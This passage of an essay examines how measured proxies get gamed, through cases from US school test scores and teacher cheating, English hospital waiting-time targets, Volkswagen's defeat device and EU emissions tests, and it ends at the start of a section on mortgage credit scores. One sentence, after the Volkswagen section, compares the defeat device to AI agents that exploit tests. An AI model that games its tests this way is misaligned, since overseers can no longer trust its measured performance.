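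Kentucky's teachers had a similar impression. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Kentucky had based the test on its own curriculum standards, and many reformers believed this kind of alignment protected against score inflation. Koretz later argued in *Education Week* (2008) that even a well-aligned test leaves out some material, which teachers under pressure will neglect.

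NAEP reading scores in Kentucky did rise later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Critics pointed out that the state had also excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English, up from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent of the sample. Wise, a testing specialist, used KIRIS scores to estimate how the missing pupils would have done. Education Week (1999) reported that the rise was "clearly significant" even in his worst case. Reading in Kentucky may therefore have improved, but later and by much less than KIRIS scores had indicated.

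The best-known comparison comes from Texas, where large gains on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. White pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and pupils of colour gained 0.15, about the same as in the country as a whole. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 clearly exceeded the national ones, but the TAAS gains were larger still.

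The two tests also showed different trends in inequality. The gap between black and white pupils in Texas grew slightly on NAEP, while on TAAS it shrank to about half the size of the NAEP gap. Part of this difference may have arisen because TAAS was easy enough for some strong pupils to reach the top of the scale. But a ceiling would also have held down the overall TAAS gains, so it cannot explain their size. Klein and colleagues thought intensive preparation a plausible cause, since the state published each year's questions and the next year's test looked much the same, but they could not observe how much preparation schools did.

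Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. The correlations between these tests and TAAS were close to zero, ranging from −0.07 to 0.21. A school's average TAAS score was therefore a poor predictor of its results on the other tests, although individual pupils' scores were moderately related. The researchers warned against generalising from 20 schools in one part of the state.

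A few months earlier, another RAND team had named Texas among the states with above-average yearly gains on NAEP, as Viadero (2000) reported. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two studies as in direct conflict, and they do disagree about how unusual the Texas NAEP gains were. But real progress in Texas would not show that TAAS measured it accurately. Even in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP showed the most progress, TAAS showed larger gains.

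Measured against NAEP, state tests have exaggerated progress in much of the country. Ho and Polikoff report that between 2003 and 2005, scores in 26 states rose by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on state tests but by 0.03 on NAEP. In New York, eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by more than half a standard deviation on the state test between 2005 and 2009, but by less than a tenth on NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a larger comparison covering 2009 to 2024, found that gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years.

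NAEP is an imperfect check. Its samples are small enough that chance accounted for about half of the variation between states in their two-year changes, and it gives no results for individual schools. It also tests a national view of each subject, so if teachers emphasise fractions because their state tells them to, pupils may make real progress that NAEP does not fully measure. Reardon and colleagues note that the average gap is consistent with this explanation as well as with inflation. The gap was still about 0.05 between 2022 and 2024, when far fewer schools faced sanctions, so pressure on schools may not be its only cause.

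*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, argues that the evidence against high stakes is thin. One of the main studies, for example, names neither the district nor the tests it examined. This objection is weaker against the Kentucky and Texas results, which come from named tests and published scores. But these studies did not compare the same test with and without stakes either. They show that gains often failed to carry over to another test, but the reason is less certain.

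### Cheating in Chicago

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her classes. Such anecdotes cannot show how common cheating is, so *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) searched Chicago's test records for a combination of two signs. The first was an unusual jump in a class's scores that faded the following year, as it would if the pupils had not learned anything. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same run of answers to difficult questions.

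Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method detects blatant changes to answer sheets and would miss a teacher who allowed extra time. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected the rate of cheating.

Chicago then let them test the method, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). In spring 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had identified as likely cheaters, but held up in randomly chosen classes and, more importantly, in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. If those gains had been mostly luck, the regressional failure described earlier, scores in those classes should have fallen too. Jacob and Levitt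 could therefore separate cheating from good teaching, though probably not from coaching, since a well-coached class would also have kept its gains.

Cheating at this rate would not explain the gaps in Kentucky and Texas. Even if it raised scores by one standard deviation in 5 per cent of classrooms, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. The KIRIS reading gain was about 15 times as large. Unless cheating was far more common in those states than in Chicago, coaching and reallocation are more likely explanations.

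### Pupils near the pass mark

A proficiency rate also affects which pupils receive attention. A school gets no credit for a weak pupil who improves but still fails, or for a strong pupil who improves further. In the multitask model, each pupil is a separate task, and the school's reward depends only on those who might cross the passing mark.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach again used data from Chicago, comparing fifth-graders who took the state test just after No Child Left Behind took effect with earlier pupils who had similar scores in third grade. They made a similar comparison for a 1996 reform in which the city introduced its own pass marks. In both cases, pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably in reading and mathematics, but the weakest did not. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed.

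This differs from score inflation, because the pupils in the middle may have learned more. But the average improved while the children furthest behind, whom the law was meant to help, gained nothing. Later systems partly address this by giving credit for progress at any level, and nearly every state's system now includes a measure of pupils' growth.

### Lasting gains and who missed them

The strongest evidence in favour of No Child Left Behind comes from NAEP, the same test that cast doubt on state results. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, who had also studied cheating in Chicago, compared states where the law introduced consequences for schools with states that already had them, where the law changed relatively little. If pressure on schools works, NAEP scores should have risen further above their previous trend in the states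 where the consequences were new.

By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, with gains among both weak and strong pupils. Eighth-grade mathematics also seems to have improved, especially among low achievers, but Dee and Jacob found no improvement in reading. The fourth-grade effect is similar in size to the 0.25 that Klein and colleagues cite for the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in Tennessee. Coaching for a state test is unlikely to have produced it, because the scores come from NAEP, a separate test with no stakes for teachers. The estimate does assume that nothing else affected the two groups of states differently after 2002. Earlier research on state systems also suggests that consequences improved results, since, as Ho and Polikoff note, publishing results without consequences did not have the same positive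 effects.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming and three colleagues, followed Texas high-school pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated its schools partly by their pass rates and raised the required rate over time, so the pressure on a school varied from one year group to the next. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state test, were more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and earned about 1 per cent more at 25. Schools cannot manipulate their former pupils' wages, so at least some of the learning was real and useful. Klein and colleagues studied younger pupils, but the two findings would be compatible even for the same pupils, because a test can exaggerate a real gain.

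Deming and colleagues found no overall benefit at other schools in the same system that were safe from the lowest rating but close to earning a better one. Pupils at these schools with low earlier scores did considerably worse. They were less likely to complete college and earned less at 25. The schools seem to have improved their ratings partly by placing weak pupils in special education, which exempted them from the test used to rate schools. No Child Left Behind later required schools to test at least 95 per cent of pupils in every group, to stop them from leaving out pupils likely to fail.

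## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In the 2000s the British government judged English hospitals and ambulance services largely by how long patients waited. The objective was better and faster care, and the proxies were mostly the shares of patients dealt with within fixed time limits. As with the pass marks in American schools, a small change in a patient's waiting time could turn a failure into a success, and the trusts being judged supplied much of the data. Some trusts gamed the targets in ways that harmed patients. But the targets also shortened waits, and the four-hour limit in emergency departments probably saved lives.

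### Star ratings and time limits

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care through local organisations called trusts. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each English trust, based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of them "key". By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it to a watered-down version of Soviet planning.

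From December 2004, accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The requirement fell to 95 per cent in November 2010. The government repeatedly cut the maximum wait for planned surgery, from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. This standard applied across the United Kingdom but counted towards star ratings only in England, as Bevan and Hamblin explain in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009).

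Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of A&E patients stayed longer than four hours, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. The ambulance standard had existed since 1996, yet some trusts met it for only 40 per cent of calls in 1999–2000. It became a key target in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust met it for nearly 70 per cent of calls.

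### How trusts gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary inquiry. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening (category A) ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would let crews reach more people in time but make people in rural areas wait longer.

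Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of meeting the target of dealing with them within four hours. This may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, because waiting ambulances could not answer calls. Doctors also reported that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E performance. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients who needed admission. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

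Auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists for appointments and surgery, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to what looked like deliberate manipulation. In later spot checks at 41 trusts, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The most serious documented harm came from delayed care rather than false records. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift towards measured tasks.

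In 2004–05, according to official figures, 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported this. Patients may misjudge how long they were there, so the gap does not directly measure false reporting. Nobody systematically audited the data, and Bevan and Hood concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

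### Reading a spike at a threshold

The inspectors suspected the ambulance trusts because of the pattern of their response times. Without a target, the number of calls that crews reach in each successive minute should change fairly smoothly. At some trusts it did, declining gradually and slightly unevenly after six minutes. At others it spiked at eight minutes, which suggested that someone had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes.

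Suppose the smooth pattern predicts 100 arrivals in the minute before the limit and 90 in the minute after it, but a trust reports 150 and 40. The first count is 50 higher than expected and the second is 50 lower, so the target probably affected about 50 calls. But the totals would be the same whether staff had falsified 50 records or crews had really arrived sooner in 50 cases, so the spike does not show how people responded to the target.

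Real effort is a less plausible explanation for a spike just before the target in ambulance response times than in A&E waits. A crew that drives faster saves a different amount of time on each journey, so its arrivals should not cluster in a single minute. In A&E, hospitals installed computer systems that tracked each patient's wait and alerted doctors as the four-hour limit approached, so staff could make a decision at three hours and fifty minutes. A spike just before four hours may therefore reflect real prioritising, although this can still harm patients if doctors rush decisions or neglect people who are further from the limit.

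*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) tested whether false records could explain the spike in A&E waits at four hours. The last digits of true waits in minutes should be spread about equally from 0 to 9, whereas people who invent times tend to favour some digits. The recorded digits suggested that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. In 2011–12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which is odd if they could easily have altered a few more records to avoid a fine. Admissions and treatment costs also jumped at four hours, which changing recorded times would not by itself cause.

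These checks are convincing for most of the spike, but they cannot detect every kind of gaming. If a hospital keeps a patient in an ambulance for half an hour and then records the time of entry accurately, the last digits will look normal. The data also come from 2011 to 2013, so they cannot rule out gaming by hospitals or ambulance trusts in the early 2000s.

### Waits for surgery in England and Scotland

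Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime, so researchers could use it as a comparison. In March 2003, 10 per cent of Scottish patients on waiting lists for surgery had waited more than a year, compared with almost none in England. This difference alone does not show that the targets worked, since England might have had shorter waits before they were introduced.

In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared how the shares of patients who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months changed over time in England and Scotland. If a share fell by 15 percentage points in England and by 2 in Scotland, for example, they would attribute 13 points to the targets. The results varied between published and unpublished figures, but with both, the targets reduced long waits in England relative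 to Scotland.

This comparison, like Dee and Jacob's of American states, assumes that nothing else affected the two countries differently. False waiting-list records could exaggerate the improvement, although auditors found them at only a small minority of trusts, nine in all.

In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), Propper and colleagues added data on individual English hospitals and looked for neglect of less closely monitored work. They found that waits fell without an apparent decline in other aspects of patient care. This finding is consistent with the evidence from the eye hospital, because serious harm in one department can be too rare to affect national averages.

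### The four-hour target and deaths

Gruber and colleagues could not make the same comparison for A&E, because the target applied throughout England and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began. Instead, they used the spike in data on 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. At the time, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

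They first estimated how long patients would have waited without the target. They counted the visits in each ten-minute interval of waiting time and fitted a smooth curve to the intervals where they assumed the target had no effect, below 180 minutes and above 400. They then extended the curve across the gap to estimate the number of visits in each interval there. They chose the 400-minute limit so that the surplus of visits before four hours matched the shortage after it. The difference between the curve and the real data implied that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, for affected patients. Patients whom it moved from above four hours to below waited an average of 59 minutes less.

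Estimating the effect on treatment and deaths was harder. Patients who stay longer tend to need more care, so moving some of them into the period before four hours changes the mix of patients there. Gruber and colleagues calculated what this change would do on its own:

expected outcome = ρ × A + (1 − ρ) × B.

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving in the hour before the limit who would have left in that hour without the target. A is the average outcome without the target for patients who would leave in that hour, and B is the average for those who would leave later. Suppose that, without the target, hospitals would admit 30 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, and that ρ is 0.8. The changed mix of patients alone then gives an admission rate of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 45, or 33 per cent. If the actual rate is 38 per cent, the target has added 5 percentage points beyond the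 effect of the changed mix.

Researchers studying the four-hour target found that it led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. The extra admissions involved little further treatment, which suggests that hospitals used them mainly to meet the target, and they raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 per cent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. The reduction in deaths within a year of the visit was about 3 per cent, mainly because the same number of avoided deaths is a smaller fraction of the larger one-year total. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that one-year mortality fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. By its estimate, the cost per year of healthy life was broadly in line with what the NHS accepts for other treatments.

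Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Gruber and colleagues found that the reduction in deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the target's effect on waits, while its effect on admissions was similar across severity groups. When they instead grouped patients by how crowded the hospital was, the reduction in deaths was similar across groups even though the effect on admissions varied. They acknowledged in a summary for VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove causation. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of more than five million patients. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, although the sickest patients may also be harder to find beds for.

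The estimate of lives saved depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the patients whom hospitals moved to below four hours were typical of all those who would have waited longer. If hospitals had hurried the healthiest, deaths would appear to fall even if the target saved nobody. Patients' ages provide a check because the target cannot change them, and the ages matched what the formula predicted. The second assumption is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If hospitals delayed these patients to help others meet the limit, the estimated reduction in waiting time is too large. But Gruber and colleagues found no sign that hospitals delayed newly arrived patients with short expected waits when many others were close to four hours.

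Their results describe the incentive's effect in hospitals that already had the staff and computer systems to respond to it, so the whole policy's effect could be larger or smaller. They also leave out harm elsewhere, such as to patients whose operations were cancelled to free staff for A&E.

Even so, the study found that the same hospitals gamed the target while also helping patients. The extra admissions improved the figures at public expense and apparently did little for patients, but the target also made hospitals treat people sooner, which improved their chances of survival. Evidence of gaming alone therefore does not show that using a proxy does more harm than good.

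### The four-hour standard in 2026

The 95 per cent standard still exists, but the NHS last met it over a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that performance fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. The government's planning framework for 2026–27 onwards sets an objective of 82 per cent, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, and NHS England aims for 85 per cent by 2028–29.

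The overall figure combines very different departments. In 2025–26 major departments dealt with only 60.9 per cent of patients within four hours, while minor-injury units managed about 96 per cent or more. A trust that treats 61 of every 100 major cases in time can raise its result to 73 per cent by also counting 50 minor cases at 97 per cent, although nobody is treated faster.

NHS England also set its recent interim targets for March alone. The target for March 2026 was 78 per cent, and before the deadline NHS England planned to focus on children, patients who did not need admission and "near miss" cases, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Major departments that reached 90 per cent could earn their trusts a share of £80 million, as the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) explains.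 Performance rose from 74.1 per cent in February to 77.1 per cent in March, according to NHS Providers, which represents trusts.

This resembles the extra activity during measurement periods in the 2000s. HSJ's *Bonus fund led to 'March madness' and possible gaming in A&E* reported a royal college's concern that trusts may have gamed a bonus scheme. But A&E performance usually improves after winter, so the rise in March is weak evidence of gaming. Treating a child or a near-miss patient sooner also helps that patient, so it is a problem mainly if others wait longer as a result.

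Ambulance queues have also returned. HSJ reported in early 2026 that ambulance leaders had clashed with a large hospital trust over pressure on crews to provide "car park care" while patients waited to enter. Hospitals could be using the queues to improve their figures, as some did in the 2000s, but severe overcrowding is equally plausible. In May 2026, an average of 2,241 patients a day were waiting in A&E corridors.

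The four-hour standard gives hospitals little reason to hurry once a patient has passed the limit, because further delay does not affect their four-hour performance. The share of patients who waited 12 hours or more rose from about 3 per cent before the COVID-19 pandemic to about 10 per cent in 2025–26. Full wards are probably the main reason, since average bed occupancy has reached 92 per cent and A&E patients who need a bed must wait for one to become free. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Capital Incentive Scheme Analysis 2024 25* (2025) nevertheless recommended that rewards for four-hour performance should also depend on 12-hour waits, and the March 2026 scheme included such a condition.

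## Laboratory emissions tests for cars

Before carmakers can sell a new model in Europe or the United States, they must show, mainly through laboratory tests, that it meets pollution limits. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called a driving cycle, and instruments measure the exhaust. The true objective is low emissions on the road, and the proxy is the result on this cycle in grams per kilometre. Unlike the records that some English hospitals and ambulance trusts falsified, the laboratory figures were usually accurate, but the same cars emitted more on the road, in some cases because their software recognised the test.

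### Three ways to pass a known test

A fixed, published cycle lets regulators compare models under the same conditions and lets engineers check a design long before the official test. But a short test on rollers leaves out most of what drivers do. Suppose a cycle consists of 90 per cent gentle driving and 10 per cent hard driving, while real driving is half of each. A car that emits 100 g/km in gentle driving and 200 g/km in hard driving scores 110 on the test but emits 150 on the road. If engineers cut emissions in gentle driving to 80 g/km without changing those in hard driving, the test result falls by 16 per cent, to 92, but road emissions fall by only 7 per cent, to 140.

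This tuning is lawful. It resembles teaching the topics that usually appear in an exam, because the improvement is real but smaller than the score suggests. Carmakers can also lower the result without improving the car by using the tolerances in the procedure, for example by testing at the most favourable temperature allowed. *From laboratory to road* (2014), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, concluded that carmakers appeared to be using such permitted flexibilities in the European cycle. It did not accuse them of wrongdoing, and noted that the cycle was not originally designed to measure average fuel use.

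A third response is software that detects the test and changes how the car runs. American law calls this a defeat device and prohibits it. A regulator can expose the use of tolerances by repeating the test with stricter settings, and much of the tuning by using a different test cycle. Neither check works against a defeat device if the software still detects that the car is in a laboratory.

How easily outsiders can check a car's emissions also depends on the pollutant. Burning a litre of fuel produces a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), so a petrol car that uses 6 litres per 100 km emits about 137 g/km, and a driver can work this out from fuel receipts. The amount of nitrogen oxides, which form in the engine and harm the lungs, depends on how well the car treats its exhaust, and measuring them on the road takes special equipment.

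### The Volkswagen defeat device

In 2012 the ICCT was looking for a team to measure the emissions of European diesel cars on American roads. Researchers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

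The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit on every route except the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The third car used the same type of exhaust treatment as the second, which suggests that the technology could meet the limit in most driving.

California's regulator then tested the first two cars in its laboratory on the official cycle. Both passed easily, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 g/km against a limit of about 0.043. Cold engines could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. The researchers had also checked the cars for fault codes and found none. The first car emitted up to 90 per cent more while cleaning its soot filter, but that increase is far too small to explain its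 road results.

On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the second car's emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a brief check on a motorway might have cleared the car. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they tested. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens.

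After the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The software could recognise a test from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, because the wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

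Full emissions control can make a car more expensive and less convenient to run. The first car's type of catalyst needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear the nitrogen oxides it has stored, and the second car's type uses up a fluid that someone must refill. Volkswagen had installed the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a report for Congress. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

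In Chicago, the school system could catch cheating teachers by giving their pupils the same kind of test again under supervision. Repeating the laboratory test would not have caught Volkswagen, because the exhaust was clean each time. California's two or three runs per car already gave fairly precise results, and a hundred more would have made the laboratory figure more precise without showing what the cars emitted on the road. To find the defeat device, someone had to measure the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. The same difficulty arises with AI agents that exploit tests.

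### Official and real fuel use in Europe

Europe's official figures for fuel use and CO2 diverged from real-world values more slowly, and mostly by lawful means. The ICCT tracked the gap using Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy and how far they travel. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that real CO2 emissions from new cars exceeded the official figures by 4 per cent in 2001 and by about 37 per cent in 2016.

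The EU adopted CO2 standards for new cars in 2009, setting each carmaker a target for the average official figure of the cars it sold. Between then and 2022, official emissions from combustion-engine and hybrid cars fell by 19.5 per cent, according to the ICCT (2024), but real emissions fell by only 5.8 per cent, from 172 to 162 g/km. The standards cannot be the only cause of the gap between official and real emissions, because it had already reached about 18 per cent by 2009. Carmakers had other reasons to want low figures, since buyers compare fuel economy and some governments tax cars by their official emissions.

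Drivers who record their fuel purchases on a website are not typical, but this could explain the widening gap only if they had become steadily less typical for 15 years. Díaz and colleagues think the website's data probably understate the gap, because few of the cars are company cars. Some of the increase may also have come from features such as air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road but was switched off in the old European test.

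### Who gains when carmakers game the rule

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, modelled the European case and found that buyers gain on balance when carmakers game fuel figures. The misleading figures may lead buyers to choose the wrong car, but gaming is cheaper for carmakers than real improvements, and competition leads them to pass on some of the savings through lower prices.

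Suppose a carmaker can meet the standard either with technology that adds €500 to a car's price and saves the buyer €300 in fuel, or by gaming the test, which adds €50 and saves no fuel. Compared with having no standard, the technology leaves the buyer €200 worse off, and gaming leaves the buyer €50 worse off. The buyer is therefore €150 better off with gaming, even if the official figure implied €300 of fuel savings that never came. If the technology saved €600 of fuel instead, gaming would leave the buyer €150 worse off than the technology would.

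Because a strict CO2 standard is meant to reduce harm to other people, it is likely to require some technology that costs buyers more than it saves them. In the model's simulations, the loss from poor choices was about a tenth as large as the gain from lower prices. One likely reason is that many buyers who switch cars because of a misleading figure were nearly indifferent between the two. The ranking of cars also changes little if every carmaker exaggerates by a similar amount.

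These results come from simulations, so they depend on how carmakers set prices and on how much the technology costs. Buyers' gains also leave out the standard's main purpose, which is to cut CO2. The extra CO2 harms many people who never bought the cars. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Reynaert and Sallee added that a carmaker that games the test while all the others are honest gains roughly three times as much under a CO2 policy as it would without one. Even a carmaker that would prefer to report realistic figures may therefore be pressured to game the test.

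### A new cycle and tests on the road

From 2017 the EU replaced the old driving cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in which speed varies more, as it does on the road. In a sample of 158 cars, the new test gave CO2 figures about 21 per cent higher on average. The ICCT first estimated that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions was 14 per cent for 2018 cars tested this way, compared with a high of about 40 per cent under the old cycle. It later revised the 2018 figure to about 8 per cent, but found that the gap had grown to 14 per cent by 2022.

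The new cycle was as public as the old one, so carmakers could tune cars to it too. But at first they had a reason to want high results, because the EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from the early figures. British banks had expanded their deposits for a similar reason before the corset's limits returned. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by T&E, a European campaign group for cleaner transport, calculated that raising laboratory results by 10 g/km would eliminate more than half of the standard's fuel savings up to 2025. If carmakers did inflate their early results, the small gap in 2018 was partly due to that rather than to a realistic test.

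The EU added road tests for nitrogen oxides, using portable instruments like those used in California. A study by the ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, with most of its European measurements provided by groups involved in drafting the new rules. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass both road and laboratory tests, although the EU at first allowed road emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

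Road tests are much harder for software to recognise than laboratory tests, because traffic, hills and weather differ on every trip. Carmakers still have an incentive to tune cars for the test, because the rules specify which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count as a valid trip, and carmakers have less reason to control emissions outside those limits.

### Data from cars' own fuel meters

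For CO2, the EU can now measure the true objective almost directly. Since 2021, all new combustion-engine and hybrid cars have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and manufacturers collect the readings. In September, the European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest set, which covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

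Díaz and colleagues used the meter data for cars registered up to 2023. The table shows how far real emissions exceeded the official ones.

| Year of registration | Petrol (%) | Diesel (%) | Plug-in hybrid, petrol (%) | Plug-in hybrid, diesel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 257 | 370 |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 318 | 427 |
| 2023 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 387 | 736 |

The measured gap depends on the sample. The European Commission's first report on the meters put it at 23.7 per cent for petrol cars registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues had data from many more cars and weighted the data to match actual sales. Their figures for 2023 are less certain than those for earlier years, because they had usable readings from only 13 per cent of that year's cars.

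Official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the estimated real reduction was only 1 per cent. The standards probably still helped the climate by encouraging carmakers to sell battery electric cars.

### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains and an engine for longer trips. Their official emissions depend on an assumed share of electric driving, called the utility factor:

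official emissions = U × E + (1 − U) × F,

where U is the utility factor, E is emissions in electric mode and F is emissions once the battery has run down. If E is zero and F is 150 g/km, a utility factor of 84 per cent gives an official figure of 24 g/km. With a factor of 27 per cent, the figure would be about 110.

Official estimates for plug-in hybrids assumed that over 84 per cent of driving would be in electric mode, but researchers found that the share was 27 per cent in practice, according to Gizmodo's *I Think It's Quite a Scandal*. The engine also sometimes runs in electric mode, which widens the gap between official and real emissions. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* calculated from the newest EU data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km, about 500 per cent more than the official 24 g/km. They emitted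 only 14 per cent less than conventional cars.

Much of this failure requires no deception by carmakers. Drivers charge their cars less often than the formula assumes, and most probably don't know about the utility factor. But carmakers can lower the official figure by fitting a larger battery, because a longer electric range raises the assumed share of electric driving. The car's emissions on the road fall only if drivers charge it. Euractiv's *Voitures hybrides rechargeables*, an account of a 2026 ICCT report, attributes the growing gap between official and road figures at longer ranges mainly to drivers charging less than expected.

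The EU reduced the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans a further cut in 2027. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, expected the average gap to fall from more than 300 per cent to about 100 per cent after the first change and about 40 per cent after the second. Carmakers have already adapted by extending electric range, which T&E's *Still smoking* (2026) found offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions that the 2025 change would have caused in upgraded models. The European carmakers' association wants the EU to cancel the 2027 change.

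## Credit scores in American mortgage lending

Between 1997 and 2006, American lenders sold a growing share of their riskier mortgages to investors, who judged the loans by a few reported figures such as the borrower's credit score. The true objective was loans that borrowers would repay, and the proxy was the default risk that statistical models calculated from those figures. The models were fitted to past loans, so this case is closer to machine learning than the cases of exhaust tests and hospital targets are. They badly underestimated defaults on later loans, probably in part because lenders had stopped gathering information that investors could not see.

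### Selling loans on reported figures

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. In securitisation, the lender sells the loan to a firm that pools it with many others and sells claims on the repayments to investors, who take on most of the risk without having met the borrower. Subprime loans go mostly to riskier borrowers and carry higher charges. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, report that lenders securitised about 30 per cent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006.

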